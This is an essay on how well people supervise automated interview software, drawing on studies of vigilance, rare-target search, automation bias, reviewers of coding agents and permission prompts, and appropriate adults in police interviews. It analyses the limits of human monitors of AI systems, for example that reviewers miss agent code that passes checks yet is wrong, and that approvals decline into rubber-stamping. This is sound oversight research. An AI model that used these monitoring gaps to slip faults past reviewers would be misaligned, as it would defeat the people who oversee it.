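When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A supervisor who only watches one interview may do well, at least for half an hour. One who also writes up the previous case and answers the phone is in the same position as the people who were also steering. Experience is unlikely to protect her. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that experts become complacent too and that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency.

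### Rare faults are easier to miss

If automated interviewers improve, their faults will become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked observers to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half the participants had only one chance to answer, and they showed much the same effect. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed far fewer of the rare tools. They had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

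Radiologists miss rare targets too. When researchers slipped known cases into radiologists' ordinary workload of mammograms, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same 100 cases, half of which were cancers, in one sitting. Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that the important result was the difference between the two rates, and that the 30% shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well the hospital's radiologists perform.

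| Search task | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage-like images, 2005 | 7% | 30% | Fleck and Mitroff |
| Tools, one chance to answer | 10% | 31% | Fleck and Mitroff |
| Tools, previous answer reversible | 4% | 10% | Fleck and Mitroff |
| Mammograms | 12% | 30% | WBUR |

However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology study in which rarity made no significant difference to accuracy. They argue that radiologists work too slowly to make the hasty mistakes their own participants made. The later mammogram result suggests that working slowly doesn't fully protect against the effect of rarity.

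In the group with one chance to answer, people caught 90% of tools when tools were common and wrongly reported a tool in 0.70% of the other images. When tools were rare, they caught 69% and wrongly reported a tool in 0.06% of the other images. From these rates, signal detection formulas give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 in both conditions, while the threshold (c) rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. Participants could tell tools from toys equally well in both conditions, but they were much more reluctant to report a tool when tools were rare.

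*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. The threshold rose strongly when targets were rare, and sensitivity did not reliably change. The rise was larger when participants were told after every answer whether they had been right. Supervisors seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for them. The paper also found signs of publication bias, which would inflate the average effect. Some rise in the threshold is reasonable, because an odd-sounding question is less likely to be a fault when faults are rare.

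Most of this research used still images, but a live supervisor watches something that keeps moving. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, some participants watched letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw the target letter. A popular explanation for the misses had been that people give up on each image too soon, but this task had no separate images. Rarity still increased misses about as much as it did in still displays, and people missed more targets overall. Of the rare-target experiments, this is probably the closest to live supervision.

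A supervisor also has to look for something vaguer than a letter. Leading questions, for example, are a category whose members can have almost any wording. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which observers searched simultaneously for particular objects and for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, observers missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the particular objects.

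People who spot common faults may still miss rare ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor might catch most repeated questions but miss the one threat in a thousand interviews.

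Several obvious remedies have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them the areas they haven't yet looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success planting extra targets among the ordinary cases, but the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting leading questions in a supervisor's workload might therefore do little to help her detect threats.

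### Losing track of the interview

People who only monitor a process also tend to lose their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Researchers call this grasp situation awareness and its loss the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice, yet leaves them to handle the rare emergencies.

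In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them several minutes in advance of conflicts between aircraft. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when controllers had worked by hand. The result fits the idea that they had lost track of the traffic, but complacency could have had the same effect.

A human interviewer has to remember what the witness said to choose the next question, but a supervisor can follow along without remembering it. Suppose a witness says in the fourth minute that the robbers came on foot, and in the twentieth the software asks where they parked. The question sounds ordinary to anyone who missed or forgot the earlier answer. A supervisor who has just switched from another interview is especially likely to miss the mistake, even if she is alert and looking at the question.

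A supervisor who receives only a summary has not followed the interview itself. She can question a knife that the software has invented, because it appears in the summary. But if the software has dropped the witness's "I'm not sure, it was dark", the summary still reads well, and she has to compare it with the recording or the transcript to find the omission.

### People checking AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents face a similar problem, because wrong code can look finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to oversee a coding agent through six tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects (39%), although they had been warned in the instructions that passing did not guarantee correct code. In 34 of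 the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agency would therefore learn little about missed faults by asking supervisors how sure they are.

People readily noticed when the checks failed visibly, but their extra caution may have worn off quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The pattern resembles what complacency research would predict, which is that a single success is enough to restore trust.

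Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Either practice or the feedback could explain the improvement. If the finding about skill carries over to interrogation, an agency should choose supervisors who know how to interview witnesses over those who are used to chatbots.

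The largest experiment on workload concerns permission prompts, in which an AI agent asks its user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. To test how well people review the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

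Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was arguing for an automatic check to replace the prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, but that comparison leaves out how often it blocked safe ones. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The people who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, 17% is a poor detection rate for testers who knew someone was evaluating them and hadn't yet had much time to tire.

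Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, but only 3% of individual commands. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may disagree with them as a matter of taste. Plans also give users something to judge, which many prompts don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Some users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. Others had approved a harmless-looking command without being able to see what it would do to their files. A supervisor who has to approve a one-line summary of a 40-minute interview similarly can't see much of what happened in it.

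*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If an agency has a high approval rate, showing supervisors evidence that the software is unreliable won't help much if they already distrust it but have too many cases.

### How much can a reviewer read?

Airport screeners take 3 to 5 seconds to check a bag, and radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds to read an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, according to figures that Fleck and Mitroff cite. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, so the figures don't prove that an extra five minutes would have exposed the missed defects.

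A reviewer can get a rough impression of an X-ray at a glance but has to read a transcript. At 150 spoken words a minute, a 40-minute interview produces 6,000 words, or about a dozen pages. A 15-word leading question is 0.25% of that text. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 25 minutes per transcript and can read about 17 in seven hours, without taking breaks or listening to any of the recordings.

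If the agency assigns her 60 interviews a day, she has seven minutes for each and can read 28% of the transcript. If faults are equally likely on every page, she will on average catch at most 28% of them, however alert she is. She could do better by choosing her pages well, for instance by starting with the passages about the suspect's appearance. She could also skim the whole transcript, but each fault would then be easier to miss than in a careful reading.

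### Eight interviews and one supervisor

Live supervision has a similar limit. Suppose a supervisor is responsible for eight interviews at once, can follow only one at a time and gets no alerts. If a very brief fault occurs in one of them at random, there is a 12.5% chance that she is watching that interview. If she notices 60% of the faults that occur in the interview she is watching, she will notice 7.5% of all faults.

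A longer fault gives her slightly better odds. If she spends T seconds on each of N interviews in turn, and a fault lasts d seconds, then

P(she sees at least part of it) = (T + d) ÷ (N × T)

This holds as long as the fault ends before she could return to that interview. With one minute per interview and a ten-second fault, the chance that she hears any of the fault is 70 ÷ 480, or about 15%. The chance that she hears all of it is 50 ÷ 480, or about 10%. Switching interviews more often makes her more likely to hear some of the fault but less likely to hear all of it, and she knows less about what each witness has already said.

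Experiments on whether attention declines when people watch several displays have had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one in which the performance of people monitoring three displays began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. Even a supervisor who never tired would face the one-in-eight limit, which only fewer interviews, more staff or some form of alert can change.

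Alerts greatly change how many faults a supervisor notices. In a hypothetical case, the software flags 80 of 100 brief faults, and the supervisor spends half her time opening every alert and replaying the passage. She isn't following any interview live during a replay, so her chance of following the right interview when an unflagged fault occurs halves to one in sixteen.

| Arrangement | Of 80 faults the software can flag, she sees | Of 20 it can't flag, she sees | Total of 100 |
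|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Alerts, and she keeps watching in between | 80 | 1.25 | 81.25 |
| Alerts, and she watches nothing else | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With alerts, the supervisor sees more than six times as many faults. But if she stops watching between alerts, the total drops by only about 1%, so neither she nor the agency is likely to notice that she has stopped. She then misses all 20 unflagged faults, which are omission errors. The complacency experiments suggest that she will gradually stop watching between alerts if they are predictable and she has other work to do.

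The example optimistically assumes that she opens every alert, which is hard when two arrive together or when the software flags too much, as happened in a trial of the AVATAR border kiosk. An alert also can't reach her until the fault has begun. If the software needs two seconds to flag a spoken question and she needs five more to open the interview and read it, the witness may already have answered.

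The fifth of faults that go unflagged are also unlikely to be a random sample. Software can detect a threat, or a question repeated four times, from the words alone. To flag a question about a car that never existed, it would need information that there was no car, and interviewing software with that information would probably not have asked the question.

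## Judging a fault: deference to the machine's answer

Once a supervisor has noticed something odd, she still has to decide whether the software is wrong. For example, a summary may state that the witness mentioned a knife when the word on the recording could be "wife", or a credibility score may mark an ordinary-sounding answer as deceptive. In experiments on choices like these, some people have made obvious mistakes by following a machine, while others have ignored one that was more accurate than they were. One large experiment on lie detection comes fairly close to interrogation. The other evidence comes from simulated flying, recruitment, lending and child welfare, and none of it involved supervising an automated interview.

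### Obeying the computer against the instruments

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They counted omission errors and commission errors, categories researchers have used ever since.

In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the map and gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Across 100 events, the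 aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also obeyed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six wrong instructions, and only one student obeyed none.

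Students still did better with the aid, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so human judgement added less than one event in 100. Students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors, but they also wrongly overrode it on about 5 of the 88 events it got right.

### Not looking, or not believing

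A student who makes a commission error may have seen the gauge and trusted the aid anyway, or may never have looked at the gauge. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, also showed no general preference for the computer.

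Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to check. If she is right, many mistakes that look like deference are failures to notice, and a supervisor who was shown the contradictory passage of the recording would often judge it correctly. However, the students with the written scenario had plenty of time and knew exactly how reliable each source was. A supervisor rarely knows how reliable either source is in an interview.

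Professional pilots did badly in conditions closer to real work. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, Aviation Today reported, though they said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to go on. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A supervisor who has read "knife" in a summary might similarly come to believe she heard the word.

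In Skitka's scenarios, people showed a different bias. When either the computer or the gauges indicated a need to act and the other did not, they tended to act. This tendency was strongest when doing nothing might release radioactivity, and it disappeared when stopping the car meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood. An officer faces a similar conflict when a traveller's answer sounds ordinary but the machine scores it "deceptive". Since a search or second interview mostly burdens the traveller, the officer may be inclined to act on the score.

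The obvious remedies did little. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students used the aid alone or in pairs, and having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students to verify every instruction did not significantly help, nor did printing "Verify" beside each one. Students taught about the two kinds of error made fewer commission errors (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after the normal training) but just as many omission errors. Mosier and her colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who felt accountable regardless did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

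### Biased recommendations in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job applicants within four minutes. Four of the applicants were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuited to the job. Without recommendations, participants favoured white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the white applicants for a well-paid job, participants favoured white applicants about 90% of the time, and they favoured the non-white applicants at about the same rate when it recommended only those. When the AI's bias was milder, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations, with no statistically significant difference.

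In some conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted their choices a long way towards them, and hiring experience made no detectable difference. Carelessness explains little of this, because the researchers excluded every trial in which someone picked the unsuited applicant.

But the applicants were equally qualified by design, so nothing in their résumés contradicted the AI. Each decision to break a tie using its recommendation was defensible, and the bias became apparent only over many decisions. Kyra Wilson told HR Dive that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. Supervisors could likewise fail to notice that an automated interviewer questions travellers from some countries more harshly than others, since each interview might look acceptable on its own.

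Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with human resources and banking professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of them in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed in an earlier task. One group decided alone. Another had a "fair" AI that took no account of gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

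The professionals followed both AIs to the same small extent. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI's advice every time. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), states that they "largely ignored AI advice".

The generic AI had little influence, but enough to do harm. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The professionals rejected a great deal of advice, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But they were no more likely to reject discriminatory advice than other advice, so their independence was a poor safeguard against discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them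 put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group followed the AI so much more closely. The Americans had four minutes to read five résumés, while the Europeans compared short tables of characteristics and had just written down what they valued in an applicant. People may rely less on advice when they can easily compare the evidence themselves and already have an opinion.

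On matters of opinion, people may accept a machine's advice only when it suits them. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this happened in their experiment, but their statistical analysis doesn't support that, because the professionals' own preferences carried the same weight with an AI as without one. In a 2023 paper they cite, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to judge teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. People followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not reproduce this pattern, so the evidence is mixed. If people do accept advice selectively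 in interrogation, officers would be least likely to question a "deceptive" score for someone they already distrust.

### Lie detectors and the readiness to accuse

People are usually reluctant to call someone a liar. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues tested whether an algorithm changes this in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024). They had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and the writers could earn £2 if a later reader believed the lie. The researchers used 1,536 of these statements to train and test BERT, an early language model from Google. It classified 67% correctly, catching 81% of the lies but also marking 47% of the true statements as lies. That accuracy is not unusual. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* mentions an algorithm that classified around 70% of videos from real trials correctly,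 substantially more than human viewers did.

Another 2,040 people acted as judges. Each read one statement and decided whether it was true, with a 50p bonus for being right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers divided them into four groups of 510. One group judged without an algorithm, another automatically received an algorithm's prediction, and a third could buy the prediction for 5p. The fourth group could also ask to buy it, but the researchers always told them it was unavailable and refunded the money.

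The published percentages make it possible to work out how many liars and how many truthful writers each group accused.

| Judges' access to the prediction | Liars accused, of 255 | Truthful writers accused, of 255 | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Could ask, never received it | 55 | 63 | 48% |
| Could buy it | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Received it automatically | 94 | 61 | 56% |
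| Algorithm alone | 206 | 120 | 67% |

Without the algorithm, judges accused only 19% of writers and did no better than chance. About 31% of judges who could buy the algorithm's prediction did so. They accused the writer 85% of the time when the prediction was "lie" and 6% of the time when it was "truth". Judges who chose not to buy the prediction accused 20% of writers, about the same as judges who had never heard of the algorithm.

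The buyers might have been more suspicious to begin with. In the group that never received the prediction, those who asked for it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who didn't ask, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Their initial suspicion may therefore have played some part, but it can't explain how often buyers accused someone after a "lie" prediction.

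When the prediction arrived automatically, judges accused 40% of the writers whom the algorithm had marked as lying. This average probably combines two very different kinds of judge. von Schenk and colleagues couldn't tell who in this group would have bought the prediction, but they calculated that the others must have ignored it. Their calculation uses the overall accusation rate, and it can be repeated for "lie" predictions alone. If 31% of the group were would-be buyers who accused 85% of the time, and x is the rate among everyone else, then

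0.40 = 0.31 × 0.85 + 0.69 × x

which makes x about 20%. The same sum for "truth" predictions gives about 16%. The people who wouldn't have asked for the prediction thus barely reacted to it. The calculation assumes that would-be buyers follow a free prediction as faithfully as buyers follow one they have paid for. If paying made people more committed to using it, which the researchers consider possible for higher and lower prices, then the others must have reacted more than this.

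Judges who automatically received the prediction rejected most of the accusations it suggested, but they didn't single out the false ones. About 61% of their accusations were correct, slightly below the algorithm's 63%. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told lies from truth, was about 0.4, compared with about 0.9 for the algorithm. Their reluctance protected many truthful writers only because they accused fewer people overall, including liars.

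Whether officers ask for a prediction could matter a lot at a border, where most travellers are presumably truthful. If 5 in 100 lie and the algorithm makes errors at the same rates as in the experiment, it would flag about 4 liars and 45 truthful people. If officers acted on 85% of both the correct and the mistaken flags, they would accuse about 38 truthful travellers and 3 liars. If they acted on 40%, they would accuse 18 truthful travellers and 1 or 2 liars.

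An officer who clicks to reveal a credibility score resembles the buyers, and one whose screen displays it automatically resembles the mixed group. If an agency lets staff volunteer to work with the software, it may recruit the people most likely to defer to it. Buyers tended to believe that the algorithm outperformed both them and the average person and seldom made false accusations. How guilty they would feel about a wrong accusation made no difference.

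The participants were ordinary people judging a few lines of text about weekend plans, with pence at stake and no chance to ask questions. Officers may be more willing to accuse someone, and they may have documents or other evidence. The results are most relevant to a supervisor who has little besides the person's words and the score.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more information to work with. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that converts public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical glitch made some scores wrong, and in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones.

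The workers corrected many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the cases investigated, more than half of the underestimated ones led the agency to provide services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers had less success with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-scoring cases as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake, so they were only somewhat better than chance at spotting mistaken labels. At lower scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions.

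The workers apparently did not know about the glitch. They could override a wrong score without knowing the cause, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that workers had time to check these records and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave no explanation for its scores, which may have encouraged workers to check the records. Every worker had all these advantages, so the study can't separate their effects.

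Hindsight may account for part of the result. The researchers recalculated the correct scores later, after some records had changed. For example, the agency might now consider a different adult to be the perpetrator. If an investigation caused such a change, the worker who ordered the investigation would appear to have noticed more than she did. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes mattered less than the glitch.

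The study is the best evidence here that officials can recognise a machine's errors in real work. It also suggests that they recognise some errors more readily than others, since the hotline workers were better at correcting scores that might have left a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland in which judges followed sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences but tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. An interrogation supervisor could likewise correct errors that let a suspect go and leave the ones that incriminate him.

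### Experience, feedback and visible mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm, often after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms people. It is far from universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy.

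Experience therefore helped the hotline workers, who could use it to interpret information that the score had got wrong, but it hurt the forecasters. Without such information, experience may give people little more than confidence in their own judgement. A veteran detective who dismisses a credibility score because he can "always tell" is judging independently of the software, but he may still be wrong. In the lie-detection experiment, judges who rated the algorithm as accurate tended to rate themselves as even more accurate.

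De-Arteaga and colleagues review research finding that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, and more if they have some control over it. But the mistakes they see may not be the ones that matter. A supervisor who watches an automated interviewer ask for the same address three times may start to doubt everything it produces, including an accurate summary. If the software always sounds fluent, she may trust a summary that is wrong.

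Feedback could correct both reactions, as it may have done for the programmers who caught more hidden defects after seeing their first results. The Italian and German professionals complained that they couldn't tell how well they or the AI had done. Supervisors of interviews would have the same difficulty, because an officer who releases a traveller the software marked as deceptive may never learn whether she was lying.

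### When a person and a machine do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

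Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, so more capable AI has evidently not removed the problem. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 figure also rests on just 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

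"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard. Researchers know which of the two did better in each experiment, while an agency has to choose in advance. Because every measured score includes some luck, the higher of two scores also tends to slightly overstate true performance.

For supervised interviews, the average matters less than the difference between tasks. A trained interviewer may well be better than the software at recognising when a question puts pressure on a frightened witness, in which case her judgement should help. She is unlikely to be good at detecting lies from a transcript, and if the software is better at it, her changes could make the results worse. The software's advantage would still not justify relying on its score, because an algorithm can beat human judges and still mark almost half of truthful people as liars.

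Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its output. These are only correlations. The finding about explanations also fits poorly with the Allegheny study, in which workers may have gone back to the original records because they had no explanation.

### Deference in an interview

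A supervisor is most likely to judge independently if she can easily compare the software's output with evidence it did not produce, knows the rules, has time and has done the work without the software. She is more likely to defer if checking takes effort, if the output calls for action, or if she asked for the software's answer because she believed it was better than her own. These conditions vary within a single interview, so the same supervisor might judge the questions well but the score poorly.

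| What she has to judge | What she can compare it with | What she will probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A threat or an openly leading question | The rules and her own training | Judge for herself |
| A summary or draft statement | The recording, if she opens it | Accept it unless she sees the contradiction |
| A question with a false premise | The case file, which may not settle it | Accept it |
| A credibility score | Often only her own impression | Follow it if she asked for it, otherwise give it little weight |
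| Harsher questions for one group | Many interviews side by side | Accept each interview separately |

The last column is an inference from other kinds of work. It is also the least reassuring for credibility scores, because a supervisor can follow or ignore a score whether or not it is right. To tell whether it is right, the supervisor needs other evidence, such as a travel document, a phone record or another witness.

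The advantages that helped the hotline workers may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who join after a tool arrives will do as well as those who learned to decide without it. The first supervisors of automated interviews would probably be experienced interviewers, but their successors might never have questioned anyone.

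## Stepping in: what observers of human interrogations do

A supervisor who decides that the software is wrong still has to act, which may mean interrupting an interview while a detective waits for the result or discarding a statement that her colleagues want to use. The evidence on this step comes entirely from interviews conducted by humans in England and Wales, where the law provides for other people to be present to protect the suspect.

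Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) and its codes of practice, suspects can have a free lawyer, and a child or vulnerable adult must also have an appropriate adult, who may be a parent, a social worker or a trained volunteer. Appropriate adults are there to support the suspect, help with communication and see that the police conduct the interview properly and fairly. They and the lawyer can object to a question, but the officer runs the interview, so a supervisor with a stop button would have more power than either.

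### One occasion in eight

Farrugia and Gabbert (2019), in *The 'appropriate adult'*, counted how often appropriate adults spoke up when they should have. They studied 27 transcripts of interviews held by five police forces between 2002 and 2015. Custody records listed all the suspects as having a mental disorder, and police questioned 20 of them about murder or attempted murder. The researchers compared each transcript with a list of duties drawn from official guidance and earlier research, and marked the interventions the appropriate adult made and missed. A serving police officer independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with them 95% of the time.

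On average, appropriate adults made 1.04 appropriate interventions per interview and missed 7.48. The share of occasions they took was therefore

1.04 ÷ (1.04 + 7.48) ≈ 12%

or about one in eight. (The figures for the separate types of intervention add up to slightly different totals, which would make it about 14%.) Over all 27 interviews, they took about 28 occasions and missed about 202. The number of interventions also varied a lot between interviews, so a few active appropriate adults probably made most of them.

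| Occasion for intervening | Missed, per interview | Taken, per interview |
|---|---|---|
| The officer challenges the suspect improperly | 1.41 | 0 |
| The suspect misunderstands or needs clarification | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| Nobody acknowledges distress or a mental health problem | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| The suspect is guessing | 0.74 | 0 |
| The interview is long or a break is due | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| The officer leads the suspect | 0.59 | 0 |

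Appropriate adults sometimes helped when a suspect was confused or upset. But officers challenged suspects improperly or asked them leading questions about 54 times, and Farrugia and Gabbert list no intervention in which an appropriate adult objected to the officer's questioning. On about five occasions, the appropriate adult began questioning the suspect instead.

The 12% covers three of the five steps from fault to correction, because an appropriate adult who said nothing may have missed the fault, not recognised it as one, or decided to keep quiet. If appropriate adults noticed 60% of the faults and recognised 60% of those as faults, they must have acted on about a third of the ones they recognised. The chance of acting on a recognised fault is at least 12% and could be much higher.

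The sample was small and included only suspects who had given the police an account. The researchers worked from transcripts, which leave out tone of voice and gestures, and they could reread passages that the appropriate adult had heard only once. The researchers didn't know which appropriate adults were trained and which were relatives. A lawyer attended 23 of the 27 interviews, and some appropriate adults may have left the objections to the lawyer.

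A newer study avoids some of these problems. Researchers at the University of Nottingham (2026) analysed recordings of 51 police interviews with children, 40 of them chosen at random from London custody suites. Relatives acted as appropriate adults in 29 interviews and intervened helpfully in two, both times over the child's welfare. In one, a father asked his 12-year-old son, who was upset and shaking, whether he wanted to stop. Neither the police nor the boy's lawyer had responded to his distress. In two other interviews, the relative apologised to the officer for behaviour that the child denied or described differently.

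Officers in these interviews often asked leading or needlessly repetitive questions. None of the appropriate adults objected, whether they were relatives or came from an organised scheme. The kind of training these schemes provide therefore doesn't seem enough to make people challenge an officer's questions.

Observers who intervene usually have a good reason. Medford, Gudjonsson and Pearse (2003), in *Efficacy of the Appropriate Adult Safeguard During Police Interviewing*, analysed 501 interviews that the Metropolitan Police held in February 1997. Appropriate adults made more than four times as many appropriate interventions as inappropriate ones, mostly to deal with legal and procedural formalities. In Farrugia and Gabbert's sample the ratio was about three to one. Appropriate adults seem to need a lot of provocation before they speak, so encouraging them to intervene more often might do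 more good than harm. But the additional interventions would come from people who now stay quiet because they are unsure, and more of those interventions could be mistaken.

### What lawyers object to

Lawyers, who know the rules better than parents do and are used to dealing with the police, intervene more often. In the Nottingham study, a lawyer attended 50 of the 51 interviews and made at least one potentially helpful intervention in 27. Some lawyers asked for a break, clarified a question or reminded the child of their legal advice. In six interviews, the lawyer challenged whether the questioning was relevant or appropriate.

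*England and Wales*, Kemp and Hodgson's study of how police question juveniles, draws on 12 recorded interrogations and on discussions with police, lawyers, appropriate adults and young people. Lawyers attended nine interrogations and intervened in eight, four times because the police were putting the young person under pressure. In one case, an officer asked a Vietnamese boy, through an interpreter, whether he had been involved in supplying drugs. He replied, "Yes, I was arrested at the house yesterday." His lawyer saw that this could sound like a confession and asked the officer to rephrase the question. The officer did, and the boy denied any involvement.

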